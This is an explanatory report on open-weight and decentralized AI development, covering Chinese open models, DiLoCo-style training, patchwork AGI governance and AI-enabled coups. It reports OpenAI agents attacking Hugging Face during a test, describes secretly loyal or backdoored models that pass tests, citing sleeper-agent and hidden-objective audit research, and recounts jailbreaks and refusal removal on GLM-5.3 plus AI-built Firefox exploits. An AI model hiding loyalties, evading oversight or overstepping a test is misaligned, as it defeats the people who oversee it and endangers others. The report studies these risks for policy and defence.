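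In September 2025 Alibaba counted more than 600 million downloads of its Qwen models and over 170,000 models that other people had derived from them. Both numbers may overstate how much the models are used, because a company's servers may download the same model thousands of times, and a derived model may be a trivial variation that nobody uses.

Derived models can carry improvements from one country to another. In January 2025, DeepSeek published R1 along with smaller models from Alibaba and Meta that it had trained on R1's answers. An American model thus gained reasoning skills in China and was released again for everyone to use. Research also spreads through shared open models. Lambert (2026) recalls in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that scientists in both the US and China used to experiment on Meta's Llama, though they now mostly use Qwen.

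But outsiders rarely advance the frontier, and the largest models are hard for them to use. Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes compressed, far too much for a home computer. People with ordinary hardware have to wait for smaller models. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put that delay at a year or less after a closed model first reached the same level.

### Why Chinese companies publish their weights

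Chinese companies have commercial reasons to give away models that cost a lot to train. Many foreign businesses will not send their data to servers in China, but they may run a Chinese model on their own machines. Businesses that do this also supply the chips, which helps a developer that is short of them.

Open models also attract investors. According to *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, Chinese developers need to be seen as keeping up with the frontier to raise money and win users. By CAISI's account, Z.ai earned $105 million in 2025, and in July 2026 the stock market valued it at $65 billion, more than 600 times as much. Such a company depends much more on its investors' expectations than on its current customers.

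Publishing also lets Chinese developers build on one another's work. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2 closely followed the design of DeepSeek V3. Lambert thinks this sharing gives China the best chance of a discovery that puts open models ahead. The Chinese government also supports open-source AI. Widely used Chinese models give the country influence abroad, and American companies cannot switch them off.

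These motives could weaken. A developer that took the lead would have more to gain from selling access and less need to advertise. Alibaba already offers some of its strongest models, including Qwen3-Max, only through its own service. Money could also run out. In mid-2026, Interconnects predicted that Chinese open-weight developers would have trouble raising funds as soon as the end of the year, and that their models would fall behind three to nine months after that.

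Security is another reason to hold models back. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai was at first giving GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners. Abdullahi's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* describes how Z.ai delayed the weights while it finished its safety work; Z.ai later published them. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot deliberately made that model worse at writing code that exploits security flaws before releasing it. So far, Chinese companies have responded to security risks by delaying or changing their models, but they have kept publishing them.

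### China's draft export controls

The Chinese government could overrule the companies. On October 16, 2026, its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or scientific papers, as well as access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Other open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process.

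Models that people can already download are therefore exempt from the new rules, but the exemption doesn't cover a future model that is not yet public. If such a model used a restricted technology, its developer would apparently need a license to publish the weights, even if the license was easy to get. It could sell foreigners access to the model without one. The current draft is favorable to open source, but it would give Beijing a way to stop the release of an AGI and make a closed service the simpler choice for a company that wants to release quickly.

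China's commerce ministry says most AI technology will stay freely exportable. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

### The American response

The US used to lead in open models because of Meta. By 2026 Meta was selling access to its new Muse Spark model without publishing the weights, and in Lambert's view every open model that attracted wide attention was Chinese. The Trump administration's 2025 AI plan had called for more American open models. That August, the National Science Foundation and the chip company Nvidia promised $152 million to Ai2, the research institute where Lambert works, to build open models for science.

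American companies have since returned to open models. Interconnects cites Google's Gemma 4, Nvidia's Nemotron and models from the startup Arcee AI, and expects the US to start regaining users slowly in early 2027. Amazon's Ergo is the strongest of the new American models so far, but is still about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. Google and Amazon can afford to give away an open model because it supports their larger businesses in cloud computing and other services. But they have less reason to publish their best work, because they can sell it.

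Some Americans would rather restrict open models than compete with them. Interconnects considers a ban impractical because training a model close to the frontier costs little compared with serving it to millions of people. If the US banned open models above a certain size, another country would eventually train and publish one. This argument is convincing for models some way behind the frontier, but weaker for the first AGI, which only a few companies might be able to build. The White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models reportedly did not cover open ones in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

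### Perpetual catch-up

Lambert, one of the best-known advocates of open models, predicted in February 2026 that the best of them would most likely stay 6 to 9 months behind the best closed ones. Every few months a new open model seems to have almost caught up, and then closed developers release something that can do more valuable work. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts the historical lag at 6 to 18 months.

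He admits that the gap should have grown by now. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have far more computing power, data and money, but these have given them only a small lead. One possible reason is that each further improvement takes a much larger increase in computing power.

Lambert thinks newer training methods will help the closed companies. Open developers have gained a lot from distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, in this case a closed model. Developers now rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and its successes shape its later behavior. Distillation helps less with this, and access to real tasks helps more. Millions of people use closed agents such as Claude Code in their jobs, so Anthropic and OpenAI can see which tasks matter and where their models fail. A company that publishes a model's weights learns much less about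 how people use the model.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is some evidence against this. It came out eight months after Lambert's prediction, and its main advance over Kimi K3 was much more reinforcement learning. On Raschka's index it was about two months behind at its release and three months behind in December, much less than the six to nine months Lambert expected. Lambert could reply that the index doesn't measure the difference he has in mind, since he thinks closed models are more reliable on work that benchmarks do not capture. The 13th place in the ranking of real sessions supports him.

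He thinks open models could take the lead in two ways, both unlikely. Developers might learn to combine separately trained parts of models, so that many groups could each contribute a part. Or training might become at least 100 times cheaper, which would let many more groups try.

### First, or soon after?

Open work could reach AGI first if a Chinese company overtook the American ones and still published its weights. But overtaking them would make the company less likely to publish, because it would have a product nobody else could sell, and the Chinese government might not want to share it. Even a company that intended to publish would have the AGI to itself for a while, as Moonshot had Kimi K3.1 Pro for at least 12 days.

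It is much more likely that a closed developer would build the first AGI and an open model would match it later. If the present lag held, matching it would take roughly three to ten months from the AGI's public release, plus however long its developer had kept it secret. But if the AGI sped up its owner's research, the same lag in months could mean a much larger gap in ability, and either government could forbid the open model's release. If neither did, a single company, most likely in China, would probably build the open AGI. Judging by BLOOM and its European successors, a model built jointly by many countries would probably arrive years later.

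## Whether AGI could be built without one large data center

BLOOM's volunteers lived in many countries, but they trained their model on one supercomputer. Decentralized training is an attempt to use computers scattered around the world instead, so that a project would not need a company or government to lend it a data center. Some researchers also think AGI might not have to be a single model, because many limited AI systems could reach general intelligence by working together.

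### Why ordinary training needs fast links

Developers usually train a large model by giving copies of it to many groups of chips. Each group processes a different part of the same batch of data and calculates how every weight should change. The groups average these changes, called gradients, and all make the same update, which completes one training step. No group can start the next step until it has the average. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the chips update one another several times per second. The largest models do not fit on one chip, so developers also split each copy among several chips, which adds traffic between chips.

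Companies build data centers to carry the traffic between chips. Chips in one server exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second, and separate servers exchange tens of gigabytes per second, as Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues explain in *Agora* (2026). A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits, or 7.5 megabytes, per second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model like DeepSeek V3 over such connections would take about 5,000 years with ordinary methods.

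Ordinary training also stalls when a single chip fails. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 chips and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. A company can swap in a spare chip and restart from a saved copy. Restarting each time would not work if the chips belonged to strangers who might turn one off every few minutes.

### How DiLoCo works

Most decentralized training now builds on a method that Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind. The name is short for "distributed low-communication". Each site trains by itself for a long time before it exchanges anything:

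1. Every site receives the same copy of the model and its own share of the data.
2. Each site trains its copy for 500 ordinary steps without contacting the others, so the copies drift apart.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with and sends the differences.
4. An "outer" update averages the differences and uses them to change the shared model. Every site receives the result and starts again.

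If θ stands for the shared weights, θᵢ for the weights at site *i* and *k* for the number of sites, the average difference is

Δ = (1/k) × Σ(θ − θᵢ)

Suppose one weight starts at 1.00 and two sites change it to 1.10 and 1.06. The differences are −0.10 and −0.06, so Δ is −0.08, and simple averaging would move the shared weight to 1.08. DiLoCo's outer update also has momentum, so the weight tends to move further if earlier rounds pushed it upward too, and less if they pushed it downward. The researchers found that this update worked much better than simple averaging.

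In the main test of DiLoCo, eight sites trained a model with 150 million parameters. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02 (lower means it predicts text better). Ordinary training with the same data and compute reached 15.30 and needed 500 times as much communication. The sites could wait even longer between exchanges, since exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. But the largest model tested had 400 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards.

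### How long one exchange takes

A model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 140 gigabytes, or 1,120 gigabits. At 1 gigabit per second, a site needs 1,120 seconds, or almost 19 minutes, to send it. If the sites exchanged data after every step, they would spend nearly all their time waiting. If they exchanged data every 500 steps, sending would add only about 2.2 seconds per step on average. Each site also has to receive the updated model, which doubles the transfer time if it cannot send and receive at the same time.

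Compression shrinks the transfer much further. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that divides the differences into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest in each block, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. Each site stores what it left out and adds it to later rounds. For a 70-billion-parameter model, this would reduce the transfer from 140 gigabytes to about 1.9, which takes 15 seconds to send at 1 gigabit per second. If sites exchange every 30 steps, sending averages half a second per step. Receiving takes longer because each site in this system downloads every other site's differences.

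Other methods let sites keep training while they exchange data. In Streaming DiLoCo, for example, sites send different parts of the model at different times. Epoch AI estimates that Streaming DiLoCo and 4-bit compression together reduce the demands on the network about 100-fold compared with ordinary training.

### From INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B

Volunteers were training small models together before DiLoCo. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a run that took them 22 days and would have taken a standard eight-chip server more than three months. The recent runs are much larger. The table's compute estimates for them use a common rule of thumb, 6 × parameters × tokens (words or pieces of words). MMLU is a set of exam questions with four answer choices each, so guessing scores about 25%.

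| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Participants | Calculations | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Approved, up to 14 sites at once | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7% on MMLU |
| Consilience, 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2% on MMLU |
| Covenant-72B, March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Open, at least 70 in total and up to 20 at once | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1% on MMLU |
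| Pluralis-8B, July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | Open, 330 computers | 2.6 × 10^22 | Close to a comparable data-center run |

The startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 with DiLoCo. Its sites trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 8 minutes exchanging updates. Covenant AI trained a model seven times as large, and its sites trained for 20 minutes at a time and exchanged updates for 70 seconds. The network is no longer the main obstacle for models of this size.

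Lidin and colleagues called Covenant-72B the largest collaborative training run over the internet so far. It scored slightly higher on MMLU than Meta's Llama 2 70B, which got 65.6%, although it was trained on about half as much data. It did worse on some other tests, including one of everyday common sense. The two models learned from different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. Llama 2 was also more than two and a half years old by then, so matching it falls far short of matching the most capable models.

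Prime Intellect's next project, INTELLECT-2, distributed reinforcement learning instead. Reinforcement learning suits decentralized training well because computers can attempt tasks separately, even with a copy of the model that is a few updates old, and send back only the results. More than 800 computers did this for INTELLECT-2, using four times as much compute as the machines that updated the weights. But INTELLECT-2 started from a 32-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had already trained, and Prime Intellect went back to conventional centralized training for the larger INTELLECT-3.

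### A thousand times less compute

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized training runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B followed three months later and used an amount of compute in the same range as the runs Epoch AI had counted, so it did little to narrow the gap.

An open project can also do better with an ordinary cluster. Marin, which began at Stanford University, publishes its code, data and experiments during training. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a run on computing power donated by the foundation of Nvidia's Jensen Huang and his wife Lori. The run uses 11 Nvidia systems for about three months and performs about 2.7 × 10^24 calculations, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). That is almost six times as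 many as Covenant-72B. Marin is open in the sense that Hibbard wanted, but it relies on a wealthy donor.

Decentralized training runs could be much larger. Epoch AI calculates that better compression would have let INTELLECT-1 be eight times as large. Developers usually increase training data in proportion to model size, so such a run would take 64 times as much compute. Exchanging updates while training continues might double the model's size again, which would quadruple the compute. Both changes together would bring the run to about 1.5 × 10^25 calculations, close to the scale of GPT-4. Nobody has tested all these methods together at that scale, and some may not work.

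Finding the computers is harder. Decentralized runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years, or around the middle of 2031. Epoch AI considers two earlier networks to judge whether there would be enough computers:

- Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins, is the largest volunteer computing project so far. At its peak it could have done about 2 × 10^25 calculations in 100 days, again about the scale of GPT-4.
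- The Bitcoin network has about $30 billion of equipment. The same money could buy a 1-gigawatt data center able to train a model with 3 × 10^27 calculations, which was enough for the frontier in 2025.

Bitcoin miners invest in machines because they earn money from them, and a decentralized training network would have to pay its participants about as well to attract similar investment. For this reason, Epoch AI thinks decentralized developers are unlikely to gather as much compute as the leading companies this decade, though they could build very large models. A decentralized project would reach AGI first only if it found a method that needed far less compute than the leading companies use, and those companies did not find it too.

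### Memory, trust and cost

In DiLoCo, every site needs enough memory for the whole model and the extra numbers used in training. Covenant AI let anyone join without permission, but it expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which in practice meant a server that very few people own.

The startup Pluralis Research tried to remove this requirement. It divided its model into seven stages, each a few layers of the network, and gave each computer only one. Data passed through the stages in order, and the signals between them were compressed about 100-fold. Most of the 330 computers had ordinary consumer chips. Over 40 days, computers joined 669 times and left 607 times. Larger models may suit this arrangement better, because computing grows faster with model size than the data passed between stages.

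Dividing the model makes training less efficient. By Avraham and colleagues' measure, the network was 63% as efficient as a data center with H100 chips, so it needed about 1.6 times as much computing power for the same training. DiLoCo has a different inefficiency, which grows with the number of sites. Using results from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Epoch AI calculates that going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If efficiency kept falling at that rate, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as one data center. A company that can afford its own data center therefore has little reason to spread training across many sites.

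Strangers can also send useless or harmful changes. Covenant AI used a validator, a program that tested whether a sample of the changes improved the model's predictions. It gave a negative score to any participant whose changes improved predictions more on other data than on the participant's assigned data, which suggested copying or skipped work. The system also limited how much any one participant could alter the model. In an average round, about 24 participants sent changes, and the system used those from 17.

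These checks can catch lazy or careless people, but a patient saboteur is harder to stop, because they might do the assigned work well and still teach the model a hidden behavior that the validator never tests for. Such a behavior matters much more in an AGI than in a model that can barely match Llama 2.

### Who coordinates a run

Anyone with the right equipment could help train Covenant-72B, but participants had no say in its design or training data, which Covenant AI had already chosen. When progress began to stall late in the run, Covenant AI's researchers changed a setting that controlled how strongly each round altered the model. The validator determined which participants' work was used. Participants exchanged their files through storage from Cloudflare, an American company.

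Pluralis wants no participant to hold the complete model. *Unextractable Protocol Models* describes a way to stop participants from extracting the weights, so the network could charge people to use the model and pay those who trained it. But a gatekeeper program controls which computers can join, and services run by Pluralis save the state of the model during training. The company itself would probably have the complete weights unless someone else ran those services.

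This approach might pay for large training runs, but it gives up some benefits of open weights. If the network cut a country off, that country could not run its own copy of the model. Goertzel's shared network has a similar drawback.

### One company with many sites

DiLoCo may help large companies more than volunteers. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that limits on electricity and cooling are pushing clusters of more than 100,000 chips beyond single data centers, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on the connections between regions. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, from Epoch AI, describes how a company could split a 10-gigawatt training run among a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first.

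Google DeepMind (2026) used Decoupled DiLoCo, a newer version of DiLoCo, to train a 12-billion-parameter model in four regions of the US. The regions were connected by links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which ordinary connections between data centers can provide. In the original DiLoCo, all the sites exchange updates at the same time, so one slow or broken site can hold up the rest. Decoupled DiLoCo is meant to fix this problem, which *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* also addresses.

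In the new version, each site sends small parts of its model to a central program called the syncer, which combines whatever has arrived without waiting for the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, so one failed about every 26 seconds. Ordinary training that could continue with fewer chips did useful work 58% of the time, compared with 88% for eight loosely connected groups, and the resulting models were about equally good. In real training, the method matched ordinary training on models of up to 9 billion parameters, which are far smaller than frontier models.

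Linking several data centers is the most plausible way to build AGI without one large one, but it probably wouldn't spread control more widely, because one company could own every site and run the system that synchronizes them.

### AGI as a network of limited systems

The second route to a distributed AGI might not require anyone to set out to build one. In 2019 the researcher Eric Drexler described Comprehensive AI Services, a future in which many AI services with limited tasks together provide superintelligent abilities. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues apply a similar idea to today's AI agents, which are models that use tools and carry out tasks. They suggest that the first AGI may be a "patchwork" of agents, none of them generally intelligent on its own.

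A group of AI agents could, for example, produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. One agent divides up the work, another searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyze them. The first agent then combines the results. If there were enough agents, and they had a common way to find and communicate with one another, such a network might eventually do every kind of task that people can do.

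Tomašev and colleagues expect this partly because of cost. The most capable model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Specialized agents fill niches, and companies compete to build systems that send each task to the right one. Even if frontier models became much cheaper, specialized models might still cost a little less. In this view, AGI is a "state of affairs" in an economy of agents. People might do some of the work, such as physical tasks, while the agents set the goals.

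A patchwork could develop gradually, or appear suddenly when someone introduces a better way to coordinate existing agents. It would have no obvious arrival date, and people might not recognize it immediately. The researchers suggest looking for networks that routinely solve many kinds of problems no member could solve alone. Another possible sign is a stable group of agents that communicate especially heavily with one another.

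The argument from cost is convincing for routine work, since a company has no reason to pay for a frontier model to sort its mail. But AGI would also have to do the hardest work that people do, and the lower price of weaker agents is no reason to expect a group of them to manage that before one strong model does. The group could do so only if the work divides into parts that each agent can handle and at least one agent can see how the parts fit together.

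### Rules for an economy of agents

A developer can test a single AGI before releasing it, but nobody can do that with a network that grows by itself. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose four layers of protection:

| Layer | Examples |
|---|---|
| Design of the market where agents trade | A controlled environment, an identity for every agent, and automatic pauses |
| Safety of each agent | Resistance to manipulation, and a reliable way to stop it |
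| Monitoring | Human overseers, and a search for groups that are approaching AGI |
| Regulation | Legal liability, insurance, and common international standards |

The market is the most unusual part. Every agent would have an unforgeable identity tied to a person or company legally responsible for it. Before taking a risky job, an agent would have to put up a deposit, which it would lose if it behaved maliciously or negligently. Agents would also pay for harm they cause others, such as the harm from filling a shared database with useless text. If activity surged, the market would slow down or stop, as stock exchanges do. Anyone with the authority to stop an agent would also need the authority to stop any work it had passed to others.

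Tomašev and colleagues think such a system might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers could watch how the agents interact instead of having to understand one model's internal reasoning. They also see problems with it. Agents are useful because they can affect the real world, but each connection that lets them do so could also let them cause harm. People might have to approve important actions, but agents could produce more requests than anyone could check. Safety checks also cost money, so careful agents might lose business to careless ones unless customers would pay more for certified agents.

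These rules work only inside the market. Agents already act on the open internet, and their owners would need a reason to move them somewhere more restricted. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face this year even though they were supposed to be taking part in a test.

### Is there one model underneath?

When *Distributional AGI Safety* appeared in December 2025, most models could not complete software tasks that take people more than about three hours. Leading models have since passed that limit, so fewer tasks require a team of agents. The claims in September 2026 that AGI had arrived were about a single model, GPT-6 Astra. They suggest that individual models are improving fast enough to reach AGI before a team of agents does, though they don't prove that AGI exists.

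Many of today's systems combine a strong model with agents, which can make the model more useful. In Tomašev and colleagues' main scenario, general intelligence instead comes from agents with different skills. They mention that the agents in a group might all be copies of one model, and count this as an advantage because copies would be less likely to have conflicting aims. If the agents were all copies, the company that made the model would have far more influence over the group than anyone else.

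One test of whether a system's intelligence is distributed is whether the other agents could still do most of the work without the most capable model. If the system would stop working, it is mostly one company's model with many helpers. Goertzel's OmegaClaw would probably fail this test, since an ordinary language model handles its conversations. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence that groups of agents can cause trouble together, but not that general intelligence can arise from many independent sources, because all the agents belonged to OpenAI.

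A patchwork is more likely to matter if individual models stop improving while agents remain cheap and get better at cooperating. It could also matter after AGI, since many companies might then have AGI-level agents that trade with one another. Tomašev and colleagues' rules would also be useful then.

### What would governments still control?

Most plans to monitor AI development assume that frontier training happens in a few large data centers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that these data centers are easy to detect and belong to few organizations. It distinguishes companies that train models across several sites from communities that train them over the internet with no central point of control.

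Governments can more easily regulate training across several sites when the sites are large data centers owned by one company. The new American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies already counts linked data centers together. A foreign country that hosted one of Google's sites could not easily stop a training run, because training with Decoupled DiLoCo would continue without that site. Losing one of eight equal sites would reduce the computing power by about an eighth. But each site has its own copy of the model, so the host country could try to seize the weights.

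*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that countries in a joint project could contribute computing power from their own data centers without sending sensitive data to a central one. LeCun has proposed something similar. This would make it easier to spread a project over several countries, as Forethought wants, but any member could leave with a full copy of the model. With Pluralis's approach, each member would hold only part of the model, much as with Forethought's encryption plan, but training would be less efficient. The members would also have to agree on who runs the syncer, since that program determines how their work is combined.

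Training by volunteers would be harder to regulate if it ever reached the frontier. For now, governments can mostly ignore it. Forethought's proposed limit of 10^27 calculations is about 2,000 times what Covenant-72B used. A network the size of Bitcoin could exceed that limit without using any large data center. Even then, a government could pressure the company that organizes the run, the service that stores the files, or the suppliers of participants' chips. Organizers could move to another country or storage service, but replacing the chips would be much harder.

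Control over a patchwork AGI would depend on which models its agents used. If the agents needed closed American models, the US government could order a few companies to cut them off. If they used open-weight models, no government could recall the copies, though it could still regulate the businesses and data centers that ran them. Tomašev and colleagues want every agent to have a known legal owner and countries to follow common standards. A country that refused could host agents that nobody was legally responsible for, and other governments would have to decide whether to let those agents trade with agents in their own countries.

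## Whether wide access limits concentrated power or helps attackers

Many advocates of wide access fear that a few people will control AGI and use it to rule everyone else. Many of their critics are more afraid that criminals, terrorists and hostile states would also gain access. Nobody has yet used AI to seize a country, so the first fear rests on an argument about future systems. There is much more evidence about the second fear because attackers already use open models.

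### How a few people could seize power

As Aschenbrenner pointed out, rulers need the cooperation of people who might refuse. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many of the soldiers were slow to follow orders, and within three hours lawmakers had got into the building and voted to end martial law.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that sufficiently advanced AI would let a small group, or even one person, seize power without such cooperation. Davidson and Hadshar also wrote Forethought's case against a single Western project, and *AI-Enabled Coups* explains their fears more fully.

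The most direct method is to replace people with AI loyal to one leader. A president could give AI systems the work of soldiers, police and civil servants, and have them obey the president rather than the law. This would not require automating the whole army, because a few battalions have been enough for some past coups, as long as other units stayed out of the way.

A coup could also begin inside an AI company. The company's head could have a model trained to behave normally in every test but to support that person in a coup. The armed forces might then install the model in their robots without knowing about its secret loyalty. If AI does most of the design of new AI, the model could build the same loyalty into later models.

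A few people might have exclusive access to AI that is better than any human at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. They could spend a long time using it to gain influence before doing anything openly illegal. This danger would be greatest after an intelligence explosion.

All this depends on AI that can reliably do the work of soldiers and officials, which today's systems can't. But researchers have already built crude models with hidden behavior. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and code with security flaws when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behavior.

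### What would stop each kind of coup

Rival developers, open weights and outside audits would each help against some of these methods more than others.

| Method | Rival developers | Open weights | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace staff with loyal AI | Help if no single person commands all the systems | Help little, and could make it easier | Help if auditors can keep a system out of use |
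| Build in a secret loyalty | Help if the government buys from several of them | Let anyone look for it | Help most, if auditors also see the training data |
| Keep the best AI exclusive | Help most, if they are close behind | Help after a delay, mostly people with many chips | Can show who uses the AI, but don't share it |

Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI to refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks. Open weights would undermine this protection, because a president who wanted obedient AI soldiers could take an open model and train the refusals out of it. A developer that kept its weights private could at least try to refuse the president's request.

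They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. An executive who built a secret loyalty into one company's drones would then still face the other companies' drones. But this would do little to stop a president who had legal authority over all the suppliers and drones.

Audits are the most promising way to find secret loyalties, and an experiment at Anthropic shows how much they depend on the auditors' access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the goal. The fourth could only use the model as a customer would, and failed. Open weights alone would give the public more access than the fourth team had, but less than the other three. The hidden goal was also fairly harmless,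 and a powerful person would try much harder to hide a secret loyalty.

### Equal weights and unequal chips

Open weights are a weaker remedy for exclusive access than they seem, because whoever has the most chips can run the most copies. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, takes up 1.4 terabytes when compressed. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so running one copy requires at least 18 chips. A university with 1,800 H100s could run 100 copies. SpaceX's Colossus 2, which has the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s, could run roughly 61,000 if its memory were proportional to its computing power. Each copy can handle many requests at once, but that does not change the ratio between the university's capacity and Colossus 2's.

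A few copies of an AGI are enough for some purposes. A newspaper could use one to search a leaked archive, and a court could use one to check the government's technical evidence without relying on a company that the government might pressure. But a hundred copies could not keep up with a research program that used tens of thousands, or defend a country against an attack that used as many.

Open-weight models would also arrive late. If they trailed the best closed models by six months or more, as they often do on demanding tests, a small group could have exclusive access to the most capable AI during the most dangerous period. Close competitors would be a faster check on that group because they would already have the chips and a similar AI.

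### Attacks with open models

In October 2026 Epoch AI tested what an attacker with modest resources could do with an open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Mozilla often publishes the code for a security fix to its Firefox browser before users receive the update. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, using only the information available when each version came out. The attacks could have stolen files and passwords from a person who merely visited a malicious web page. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours.

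The $1,000 does not include preparation. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, partly to build a realistic test environment, and around $100,000 on Google's Chrome without breaking into it. The attacks on the newest Firefox versions also used a separate flaw that was not yet public. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in the October 27 release, and the fix should make similar attacks harder. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open models will help attackers more than defenders overall.

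The AI security company Irregular tested the same model, GLM-5.3, on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. It completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions, which could be a problem for attackers as well as honest users.

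Real attacks have also increased. Martin (2026) reported on November 24, in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers use software designed to test an organization's defenses with its permission, and combine it with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used in an October attack on the European Commission. The FBI says that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

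The NCSC found that these attackers exploit familiar kinds of weakness. Their tools work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run, so they can take just minutes to find a forgotten password or key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The tools are also easy to detect, at least for now. The agency says ordinary good security would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

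The rise began soon after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in August, but the timing is weak evidence that the model caused it. The NCSC blames both open models and resold closed services, and does not say how many attacks used each. Some attackers would have used a closed service if they'd had no open model. The agency had also expected growth from both sources. It had forecast that, up to 2027, only highly capable states would get the full benefit of AI for advanced attacks, while most other groups would adapt commercial and open-source models. The Firefox experiment suggests that some advanced attacks are now within reach of much weaker groups.

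### Why safeguards on open models are weak

If someone misuses a closed model, its developer can close the account, change the model or withdraw it. The developer of an open model cannot do this to copies that other people hold. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, pointed out early in the debate that the developer of an open model cannot control who has it, how they alter it or what they use it for.

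An open model's safeguards are also part of its weights. A developer usually teaches a model a wide range of knowledge and skills, then trains it to refuse harmful requests. The refusal training mostly leaves the dangerous knowledge in place, so someone who has the weights can weaken the refusals with a little more training. A programmer's blog post from September 2026, jyn.dev's *a year to fix security*, reports that versions of an open model without its refusals appeared soon after its release.

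Attackers may not need to change the weights. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests at Anthropic. The same techniques did not work on Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3, but Epoch AI had a similar experience. It told GLM-5.3 that the Firefox attacks were a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards stopped it.

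Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive further training. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) described an early method, which trained a model against simulated attempts to remove its protections. Later that year, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues) showed that such protections could fail after small changes to the attack.

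Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out text that could help someone misuse biology, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on that kind of text. Earlier methods had lasted less than a tenth as long. The filtering did little or no harm to the models' other abilities.

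This method has limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. Someone with enough suitable data may also be able to teach a model what its developer left out. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) partly did this with Evo 2, an open model of genetic sequences whose developers had excluded certain viruses from its training data. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the results may not hold for a much more capable model that can work out some of the missing facts.

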